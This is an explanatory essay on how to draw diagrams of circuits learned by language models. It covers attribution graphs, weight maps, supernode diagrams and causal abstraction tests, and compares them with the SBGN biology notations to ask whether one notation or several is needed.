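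The newest results are for a real but very small language model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs.

They measured each of these weights' effectiveness, which is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much worse the predictions get without it. An effective weight can make the predictions worse.

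For example, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped far down the list and "E" rose to second place.

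They then removed the least effective weights and measured the increase in loss, a score for how bad the predictions are. The model's loss at the end of training was about 3.33.

| Weights removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Most of the weights hardly matter, as people had suspected, but 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million weights, for a model with a single layer. The weights that remain aren't mainly noise. In a random sample, nearly half of all the weights helped the predictions on average, though many only slightly.

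However, Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights provide 90% of the help. That would be about eight million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimate doesn't account for how removing many weights at once might change the effect of each.

Better filters therefore don't seem to be enough to make these maps readable. Turner and colleagues suspect that the features themselves are the wrong units, and that other units would need fewer connections. One idea for finding such units is to train the features so that each depends on only a few earlier ones. Another is parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activity. According to the company Goodfire, this works on attention layers as well as MLPs, which has been difficult with methods based on activity.

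Some maps across many texts connect features that tend to be active together. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin use a million tokens of text to map these connections within each layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. Their networks show how features cluster, but an edge doesn't mean that one feature affects the other, and features in the same layer can't affect each other directly.

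### Why information moves between tokens

Neither attribution graphs nor virtual weights explain attention. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model output "Sally" because the name appeared earlier. It doesn't show why the information came from that token and not from another one.

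Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill much of this gap. An attention head computes a score for each pair of tokens, one that would receive information and one that would send it. The higher the score compared with those of other possible senders, the more information moves. The score depends on the residual streams of both tokens multiplied together, so if each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into a sum over pairs of features:

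score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · bⱼ · wᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the receiving token, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the sending token, and wᵢⱼ is the head's weight for that pair. Other terms account for constants and for whatever the features do not capture.

An edge in this kind of diagram joins two features that together raise or lower a score. The score controls whether other information gets through, just as an influence in an Entity Relationship map can act on another influence. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge of an attribution graph, so a reader can trace an edge to the heads that carried it, and then to the pairs of features behind their scores.

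Haiku completes "Aunt Sally" in two stages. First, some heads copy "Aunt" to the token "Sally", because features for first names at the receiving token match features for titles at the sending token. This marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads have high scores for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they copy "Sally" there. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the sending side of these heads' scores, Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts instead.

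In another example, two answers differ almost entirely because different heads carry the information. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. In both attribution graphs, rather similar features on the word "banana" feed into the answer, but one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another set does so when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the scores of these heads flipped the answer from yes to no. The same heads seem to check whether sums are correct.

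The method still has limitations. It breaks down each attention score separately, but a token may get a head's attention only because the other tokens scored low. Each score also has a term for every pair of features, one from each token, so 100 active features at each token produce 10,000 terms. The researchers also had to use a different kind of feature, which makes the edges through MLPs less likely to hold for other prompts. Error nodes can still hide part of a computation. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the researchers found that heads attend to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature, but they couldn't fully trace how the model computes that feature.

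Other work studies attention across many texts. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns a head's computation into readable rules, in which one feature followed later by another makes some output feature more or less likely. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interactive tool for examining attention heads in large language models.

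### Networks trained to have few connections

A different approach is to train a network that is easier to draw. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of the weights in their models to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers object that other methods produce readable circuits by hiding complicated computations that nobody fully understands.

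Each node in their diagrams is a neuron, an attention channel, or a residual stream channel, and each edge is one nonzero weight, so the diagrams need no replacement model. The weights are the same for every prompt, but each diagram shows only the part of the network needed for one task.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as many nodes as they could while keeping the loss at a target level, fixing each removed node at its average activation. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

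They worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each:

| Task | Size of the circuit | Edges from its main parts to the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the right kind of quotation mark | 12 nodes, 9 edges | 41 |
| Close a list with one bracket or two | 7 nodes, 4 edges (simplified) | 283 |
| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 |

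The diagram of the quotation mark circuit is the clearest, and it shows both what information moves and why. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, single or double, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the right closing mark.

The last column of the table shows what these small diagrams hide. They may also hide connections that each part has for other tasks. The bracket circuit leaves out another 59 channels and neurons and their 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have found this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

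Still, the diagram of the bracket circuit correctly predicted a surprising failure, which supports the diagram more strongly than a fit to the behaviour it came from. According to the diagram, the model measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.02 in 100. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists, and it does. Ordinary models of similar ability make the same mistake.

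The biggest drawback of these sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. Gao and colleagues tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one so that a change in the first would carry over to the second. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to use the other type. A second trial had a weaker effect.

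Turner and colleagues report that Drori repeated the work and found that small circuits can also be unfaithful to what the model does. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models. It also notes that one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each.

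### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Supernode diagrams simplify an attribution graph by merging features with similar roles. In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model worked out the state first or had memorized the answer.

Researchers made the diagram by examining the features in the full graph, labelling them and grouping them into supernodes. It has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to "say a capital", and the two paths meet at "say Austin". The model therefore seems to reason in two steps, although the full graph also contains some shortcuts.

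The strength of an edge between two supernodes is a weighted average, over the features in the target group, of the share of each feature's input that comes from the source group. Each feature is weighted by the share of its input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose the target group has two features. One gets all its input from outside the group, including half from the source group. The other gets half its input from outside, including 20% of its total input from the source group. The edge's strength is then (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 0.4.

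To test the diagram, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group in the original model and measured what happened to the others:

- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital". The model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas".
- Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

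Then they made a graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, which gave them a group of features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" group on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" group, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is strong evidence that Haiku uses a state as an intermediate step. It would be hard to explain if the model had only memorized that Dallas goes with Austin. The researchers also chose the groups and labels before they measured the effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

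The tests are weaker evidence that the groups are the right ones. The researchers changed all the features in a group together, so a group could pass even if some of its members did nothing. They also had some freedom to choose how strongly to change the features. In the acronym example, the group for saying a word with "A" in the middle had only one feature. Reversing its activation barely changed the output, but reversing it at five times the strength did. Some direct effects on nearby features are also bound to match the graph because of how the method works, so changes in the model's answer are better evidence.

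### Who draws the groups?

People group features by hand, and the criteria vary. Depending on what they want to show, Ameisen and colleagues group features that respond to similar text, promote similar outputs, or have similar connections. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. They form one group because only the word's first letter, D, matters here. In a prompt about digital cameras, the same three features might belong in separate groups.

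A supernode can include features that mostly do something other than what its label describes. The one for Michael Jordan, for example, contains a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". So the label describes what the supernode's members do on that prompt, which may not be what they mostly do.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar outputs or connections. As of March 2025, no automatic method could produce all the groups they needed. They had more success with software that suggests labels for individual features, but still found human labels more reliable. Features arranged in a hierarchy, from general to specific, might reduce the need for grouping, and several researchers have proposed ways to train them.

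They left readers to judge whether the groups make sense, and didn't measure how coherent they are. They also didn't measure how much of the model's behaviour a finished supernode diagram explains, because the diagrams deliberately omit parts that are necessary but dull. The diagrams of addition, for example, leave out the features that recognize a math problem.

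## Do neural circuit diagrams need three separate notations?

The three kinds of neural circuit diagram partly match SBGN's three languages. Attribution graphs are the most detailed, like Process Description (PD). Maps of weights contain general rules, like Entity Relationship (ER), and supernode diagrams are summaries, like Activity Flow (AF). The comparison is useful, but it fails in several places and supports two notations better than three.

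Nobody seems to have proposed a standard notation for the circuits that neural networks learn, so whether they need three separate notations is still a design question. The arguments here are inferred from the comparison with SBGN, not taken from an existing debate.

### Notations that already exist

Most proposals are about drawing a network's architecture. *Structuralist analysis for neural network system diagrams* (2021) surveyed diagrams from leading conferences on language processing and found little consistency in notation or level of abstraction. Abbott's *Neural Circuit Diagrams* (2024) reported that there was still no standard method.

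The graphical notation that Taylor (2024) borrows from physics in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* may be the closest thing to a notation for learned circuits. Shapes stand for arrays of numbers, and the lines between them show how to multiply the arrays. Taylor uses it to draw an induction head, a kind of attention head that helps a model continue a repeated pattern, such as "Aunt Sally". *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) uses a notation from this line of work to design new networks. The notations that paper reviews show a network's operations, not the features it has learned.

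Even the definition of a circuit leaves the meaning of an edge open. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, a node can be a component such as an attention head or a unit such as a feature, and an edge represents "information flow or transformation". An edge could therefore mean a contribution on one prompt, a weight that is the same for every prompt, or the combined effect of a group.

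### Attribution graphs and PD

PD maps and attribution graphs both use separate nodes for the same thing in different circumstances. ERK inside the nucleus and ERK outside it are two nodes in PD, and a feature that is active at two tokens is two nodes in an attribution graph. The arithmetic is also similar, since a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges and, in the chemical kinetics models that suit PD, a pool's rate of change is the sum of the effects of the reactions that produce or consume it.

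Balci and colleagues describe change as the essence of PD, but nothing in an attribution graph changes form. When MEK phosphorylates a molecule of ERK, the pool of unphosphorylated ERK loses that molecule and the pool of phosphorylated ERK gains it. A feature loses nothing by contributing to another feature. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and weights of 3 and 5 to two later features contributes 6 to one and 10 to the other, and its own activation is still 2. An attribution graph therefore doesn't need process nodes or consumption arcs.

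The two also differ in scope. A PD map shows reactions that can happen in a certain kind of cell, while an attribution graph shows what happened on one prompt. An attribution graph is more like a record of which reactions ran in one cell during one second, and how fast.

An attribution graph's symbols are closest to those of AF, because its nodes are activities and its edges raise or lower them. Unlike an AF arrow, which may be indirect, an attribution edge never passes through another feature. The graph resembles PD mostly in its level of detail.

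### Maps of weights and ER

ER and maps of weights have more in common. Both show each thing once, with rules that apply in many situations, and leave the reader to work out what the rules do together. Both also avoid drawing every combination separately. Ten features that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible combinations, but if each feature is in a different layer and can affect only those in later layers, a map needs only 45 weights to cover every combination.

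The biggest difference between an ER diagram and a full map of weights is how many pairs are connected. ER is compact because most pairs of properties have no arc between them. Ameisen and colleagues point out that features are all connected, because millions of them share the same residual stream. A full map of weights would therefore have a line between almost every pair, and someone has to decide which lines to leave out. Each line would also need a number, which ER influences don't have, because a weight is nearly useless without one.

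ER is the best of the three languages for attention, because its influences can point at other influences. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the earlier "Sally" leads the model to say "Sally" again, but only because features at the two tokens match and let the information through. An ER-style diagram could show this with:

- an arc from the "Sally" features to the output
- an AND that joins the "Aunt" feature at the later token to the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at the earlier one
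- a stimulation arc from the AND to the first arc

PD comes fairly close. An author could treat tokens as compartments and attention as transport between them, with a stimulation arc pointing at the transport process. But transport removes a molecule from its original compartment, while attention copies information and leaves the original in place.

ER's "cis" and "trans" labels, which show whether a rule is about one molecule or several, might be useful too. "Cis" could mark a weight between features at the same token, and "trans" could mark one that works through attention. As in ER, "trans" would be imprecise, because it wouldn't show which other token is involved.

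However, ER has no symbol for competition. Tokens compete for a head's attention, so raising one token's score takes attention away from the rest. Unless a notation for attention built this competition into its rules, authors would have to draw an inhibition for every competing token.

### Supernode diagrams and AF

A supernode and an AF activity both stand for what something does. A protein with two functions can have two AF nodes, and a feature can belong to different supernodes on different prompts. People test both kinds of diagram by suppressing one node and measuring the effect on the others.

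Biologists often draw an AF map because they don't know the mechanism, but researchers make a supernode diagram from a detailed graph they already have, so they can always show the reader what a group contains.

A loop in an AF diagram represents feedback, such as the feedback that limits energy burning in brown fat, but a loop in a supernode diagram may result only from how the nodes were grouped. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, note that simplifying a model by merging its variables generally creates loops, even if the original had none.

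This could easily happen with the prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, where features for the two places can reinforce each other from layer to layer. If a researcher puts all the Copenhagen features in one group and the Denmark features in another, the diagram has an arrow in each direction between the groups. A reader used to AF would expect activity to cycle between them, but the information passes through each layer only once.

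There is also a difference in scope again, because an AF map summarizes a mechanism in general and a supernode diagram summarizes one prompt. Neural circuit diagrams vary in two ways, which gives four possible kinds:

| | Single features | Groups of features |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Attribution graph | Supernode diagram |
| Many prompts | Map of weights | No standard diagram |

Activity Flow (AF) belongs in the empty corner. The closest example is probably Ameisen and colleagues' account of addition. In it, features for each number feed "lookup table" features for combinations such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which in turn feed features for the answer.

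*Translation of SBGN maps* describes SBGN's languages as levels of abstraction. That description fits the top row of the table well, because researchers derive a supernode diagram from an attribution graph. It doesn't fit the left column, because a map of weights covers more prompts than an attribution graph but is equally abstract.

### The same edges with different functions

None of these neural diagrams has a symbol for how inputs combine, although all three SBGN languages do. Suppose a feature D receives 3 from feature B and 1 from feature C, and its activation is the amount by which its total input exceeds a threshold. What D does depends on the threshold:

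| Threshold | D with both inputs | D without C | D without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, the inputs add up, and an AF map would show two positive influences. With a threshold of 3, D needs both inputs, and the map would show an AND. With a threshold of 2, D needs B, and C makes D's response stronger, so the map would show a necessary stimulation from B and a positive influence from C. But on a prompt where B and C are both active, the attribution graph has the same two edges, 3 and 1, in all three cases.

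A summary based only on these edges would probably present B as three times as important as C. That is correct if the threshold is 0 but wrong if it is 3, because removing either input then has the same effect.

Ameisen and colleagues' features work slightly differently, which makes the problem worse. Each feature passes on its whole input if the input exceeds the threshold, and nothing if it doesn't. D would have an activation of 4 with a threshold of either 0 or 3.5, so both the nodes and the edges would look the same. But without C, D's activation would fall to 3 if the threshold were 0, and to 0 if it were 3.5.

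Even a very weak edge can be essential. If D had a threshold of 3.5, and B contributed 3.48 and C contributed 0.04, D would be inactive without C, even though C supplies only about 1% of D's input. Researchers could easily remove an edge that weak when they prune the graph.

This problem also occurs in real circuits. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the lookup table feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an AND, but the arrows in the diagram look just like arrows between features whose effects add up. Ameisen and colleagues know it works like an AND because they could plot each feature's response to all 10,000 sums. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the whole pathway for the last digit weakened, and the model answered 98 instead of 95.

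### Finding out how inputs combine

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find this missing information. The method sorts the connections in a circuit into AND gates, OR gates (either source is enough) and ADDER gates (the effects add up). The paper's nodes are parts of the network such as attention heads, but the same reasoning applies to features.

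Their method combines noising and denoising tests. Noising runs the model on a normal prompt and replaces some of its activations with ones from an altered prompt. Denoising runs the model on the altered prompt and replaces some of its activations with ones from the normal prompt.

Noising finds every connection in an AND gate, because losing any input changes the result. It can miss connections in an OR gate, because another input can make up for the loss. Denoising finds every connection in an OR gate but can miss some in an AND gate, where restoring one input isn't enough. Chen and colleagues therefore label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

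When feature D has a threshold of 3, removing either input silences it and restoring just one does nothing, so both connections are AND. With a threshold of 0, both tests detect both connections, so they are ADDER. With a threshold of 2, both tests detect the connection from B but only noising detects the one from C, so the connections into a single feature awkwardly get two different labels. AF's combination of a necessary stimulation and a positive influence describes this case better.

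Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they can leave out OR connections. Chen and colleagues report that OR connections typically link backup paths for the same function. Someone who read such a circuit as complete might expect the model to fail after losing one path, even though the backup would take over.

The diagram for the Dallas prompt also doesn't show how inputs combine. Suppressing either of its two paths weakened "say Austin", which would happen with an AND gate or an ADDER gate. Researchers could tell the two gates apart by starting with both paths suppressed and restoring them one at a time.

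### The argument for separate notations

The argument for separate notations goes roughly like this:

1. An edge means something different in each kind of diagram.
2. A reader who confuses these meanings will draw false conclusions.
3. Each kind of diagram therefore needs its own symbols and rules.

The first claim is true. Suppose a feature with an activation of 2 connects to a second feature through a weight of 3, and the second feature's inputs are all positive and total 15. The edge between them has a value of 3 in a map of weights and 6 in an attribution graph. If each feature were the only member of its group, the edge would have a value of 0.4 in a supernode diagram, because 6 is 40% of 15.

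The second claim is plausible. A reader who mistakes a contribution for a general rule will expect it on other prompts, where the source might be inactive or the attention heads might attend elsewhere. A reader who mistakes a weight for a contribution might see the large weight from "IN" to "utions" in Turner and colleagues' tiny model and assume that the model often makes this prediction. But nobody seems to have tested how often readers make such mistakes.

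The third claim doesn't follow from the other two, because a single language can include the different marks that different meanings need. It would follow if the diagrams also needed incompatible rules, and some of them do. An attribution graph has features at particular tokens, and error nodes that can't have incoming edges. A map of weights has neither, but to show attention it needs edges that point at other edges.

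Combining the two would also create duplicate nodes for the same feature, such as one for "Texas" at one token and another for "Texas" in general. If both had an edge to "say Austin", the reader would have to work out whether the general rule was already part of the edge for this prompt. The same problem arises if someone puts a PD pool of ERK next to an ER entity called ERK.

Attribution graphs and supernode diagrams are much easier to combine. They describe the same prompt, and researchers calculate the supernode edges from the attribution edges. A supernode can also contain just one feature, so a diagram could show some features individually and others in groups, as long as all its edges used the same scale.

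So the argument supports two notations better than three. One would be for single prompts and could show features or groups, and the other would be for rules that hold across prompts.

### Objections to separate notations

A single notation might be enough if it had several types of edge, such as a solid line for a contribution and a dashed line for a weight. This would be difficult in SBGN, which has no shared model of the biology to connect its languages. Neural networks have something like a shared model, because researchers can calculate all three kinds of edge from one replacement model. The notation could define exactly how its types of edge relate to each other, and software could check those relationships.

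This is a strong objection to a ban on mixing. The main problems with mixing would be clutter and duplicate nodes, which are good practical reasons to keep general rules in a separate diagram most of the time. But a researcher could add one general rule to an attribution graph without confusing readers by using a labelled edge.

Researchers could also store all the information in one dataset and use software to switch between views, in keeping with SBGN's idea of projections. Ameisen and colleagues' interface already lets a reader select nodes in an attribution graph and merge them into supernodes.

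The dataset would have to include the weights, because they can't be recovered from an attribution graph. Dividing a contribution of 6 by an activation of 2 gives a weight of 3, but that figure includes any effect of attention on that prompt. The weights of features that weren't active can't be recovered at all. But the weights, activations and attention patterns are enough to calculate the attribution graph.

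Switching views would help readers connect the diagrams, but the notation would still need rules so that readers know what an arrow means, whether they see it on screen or in a screenshot in a paper.

It may also be too early for a standard, because features change with the method used to find them, whereas a protein such as ERK is the same no matter who draws it. Ameisen and colleagues found that features became less general in larger replacement models. Specific features can also absorb some of the cases a general feature would cover, so that the general feature represents something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

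The shape of the graph depends on the method too. On one prompt about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps when features could write to many layers and 3.7 when each could write to only one. The names of features are also uncertain. Ameisen and colleagues at first wrongly thought that the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" detected any sum ending in 5.

These are good reasons not to standardize a list of feature types yet, but they don't justify leaving the edges undefined. If the nodes might change, it is even more important to record which method produced them. SBGN's founders similarly left contentious symbols for later levels instead of delaying the whole notation.

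Finally, people may not need circuit diagrams if AI systems can read circuits for them. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that features might eventually only need to be interpretable to AI. An AI system could work directly from a graph with millions of edges, without pruning or supernodes.

But people would still need to understand and check the system's answers. The sentence "Texas features cause the model to output 'Austin'" is as ambiguous as an arrow, because it could be about one prompt or about the model in general. If AI systems do most of the reading, symbol design will matter less, but clear definitions of nodes and edges will matter at least as much as they do now.

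### When is a summary faithful to its circuit?

A notation can make a summary's meaning clear without making the summary correct. Geiger and colleagues offer a test of correctness called causal abstraction, which treats the network as a detailed causal model and the summary as a simpler one.

To compare them, a researcher first makes an alignment. This assigns a non-overlapping group of the network's variables to each variable in the summary, and specifies how the group's values translate into values of the summary variable. For example, it might assign the "Texas" and "California" features to a variable called "state", and specify which activations count as Texas. The alignment leaves out variables that don't belong to any group.

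The summary is faithful if two procedures always give the same result. One is to change something in the network, let it run, and translate the result into the summary's terms. The other is to translate the change first, then make it in the summary.

Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment can be broken down into three operations:

- **Marginalization** removes variables and connects their causes directly to their effects.
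- **Variable merge** turns a group of variables into one.
- **Value merge** treats several values as the same, such as counting every activation above zero as "on".

They illustrate this with a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x and y. Its three middle units compute x − y, y − x and x + y, with any negative result replaced by zero. The output is half the sum of the three units. For 7 and 4, the units are 3, 0 and 11, so the output is 7.

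Marginalizing the last unit connects x and y directly to the output. Merging the other two units, and then merging their values, leaves a single variable for whether x is at least as large as y. The output is x if so and y otherwise. This summary is exact and much easier to understand than the original arithmetic.

Making a supernode diagram involves similar steps, but pruning is cruder than marginalization. Pruning deletes a node without passing on its effects, so the graph loses part of the explanation.

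The test can also show which summary of the feature D is right. Suppose B, C and D each count as either on or off. There are four combinations of B and C, and the table shows how many of them each summary gets right:

| Threshold | "D needs both" | "D follows B" | "Either is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

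Each summary is exact for one threshold and wrong for the others. Even an exact summary can leave out something important, such as how active D is. With a threshold of 0, "either is enough" is always right about whether D is on, but it doesn't show that D is four times as active with both inputs as with C alone.

A real network has too many combinations to try them all, so Geiger and colleagues use interchange interventions. They run the network on one input but set part of it to the values it would have on another. They then make the matching change in the summary and compare its output with the network's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps for which the outputs agree.

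The test that replaced Texas with California on the Dallas prompt was much like one of these swaps, and the model's output matched the summary's prediction. A more thorough test could use a prompt for each of the 50 states and swap in each of the other 49, making 2,450 swaps. If the model produced the capital of the swapped-in state in 2,205 of them, the summary's accuracy would be 90%.

This number would depend on which swaps are chosen. A summary that works for state capitals might fail for countries. If each swap uses the same input twice, nothing inside the network changes, and the test only measures how well the summary predicts the network's ordinary answers. A summary can also be faithful but uninformative. For example, a diagram with just the prompt and the answer could pass the test without showing how the model got from one to the other.

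Features raise a further difficulty because each is spread over many neurons, which it shares with other features. Earlier versions of the theory couldn't handle such overlapping groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues extended it by translating the neurons' activity into new variables, changing those variables, and translating back.

Biologists can't test an AF map this thoroughly because they can't set the state of every molecule in a cell. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change any part of a neural network with perfect precision. We can therefore reasonably expect stronger evidence for a supernode diagram than for an AF map.

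### Rules for one notation or several

Some rules would help readers however many notations researchers adopt:

- State what an edge means and what its number measures, so that nobody mistakes a weight of 3 for a contribution of 3.
- Name the model, the prompt or set of prompts, and the method that produced the features.
- Show whether a node needs all its inputs or only some of them. If nobody has tested this, mark it as unknown.
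- Link each summary to its detailed graph, so that a reader can see which features are in each group and how much the summary leaves out.
- Distinguish a connection that someone removed from one that someone tested and found to have no effect, which ER doesn't do.
- Report which changes researchers made to the network to test the diagram, and how often it predicted the result.
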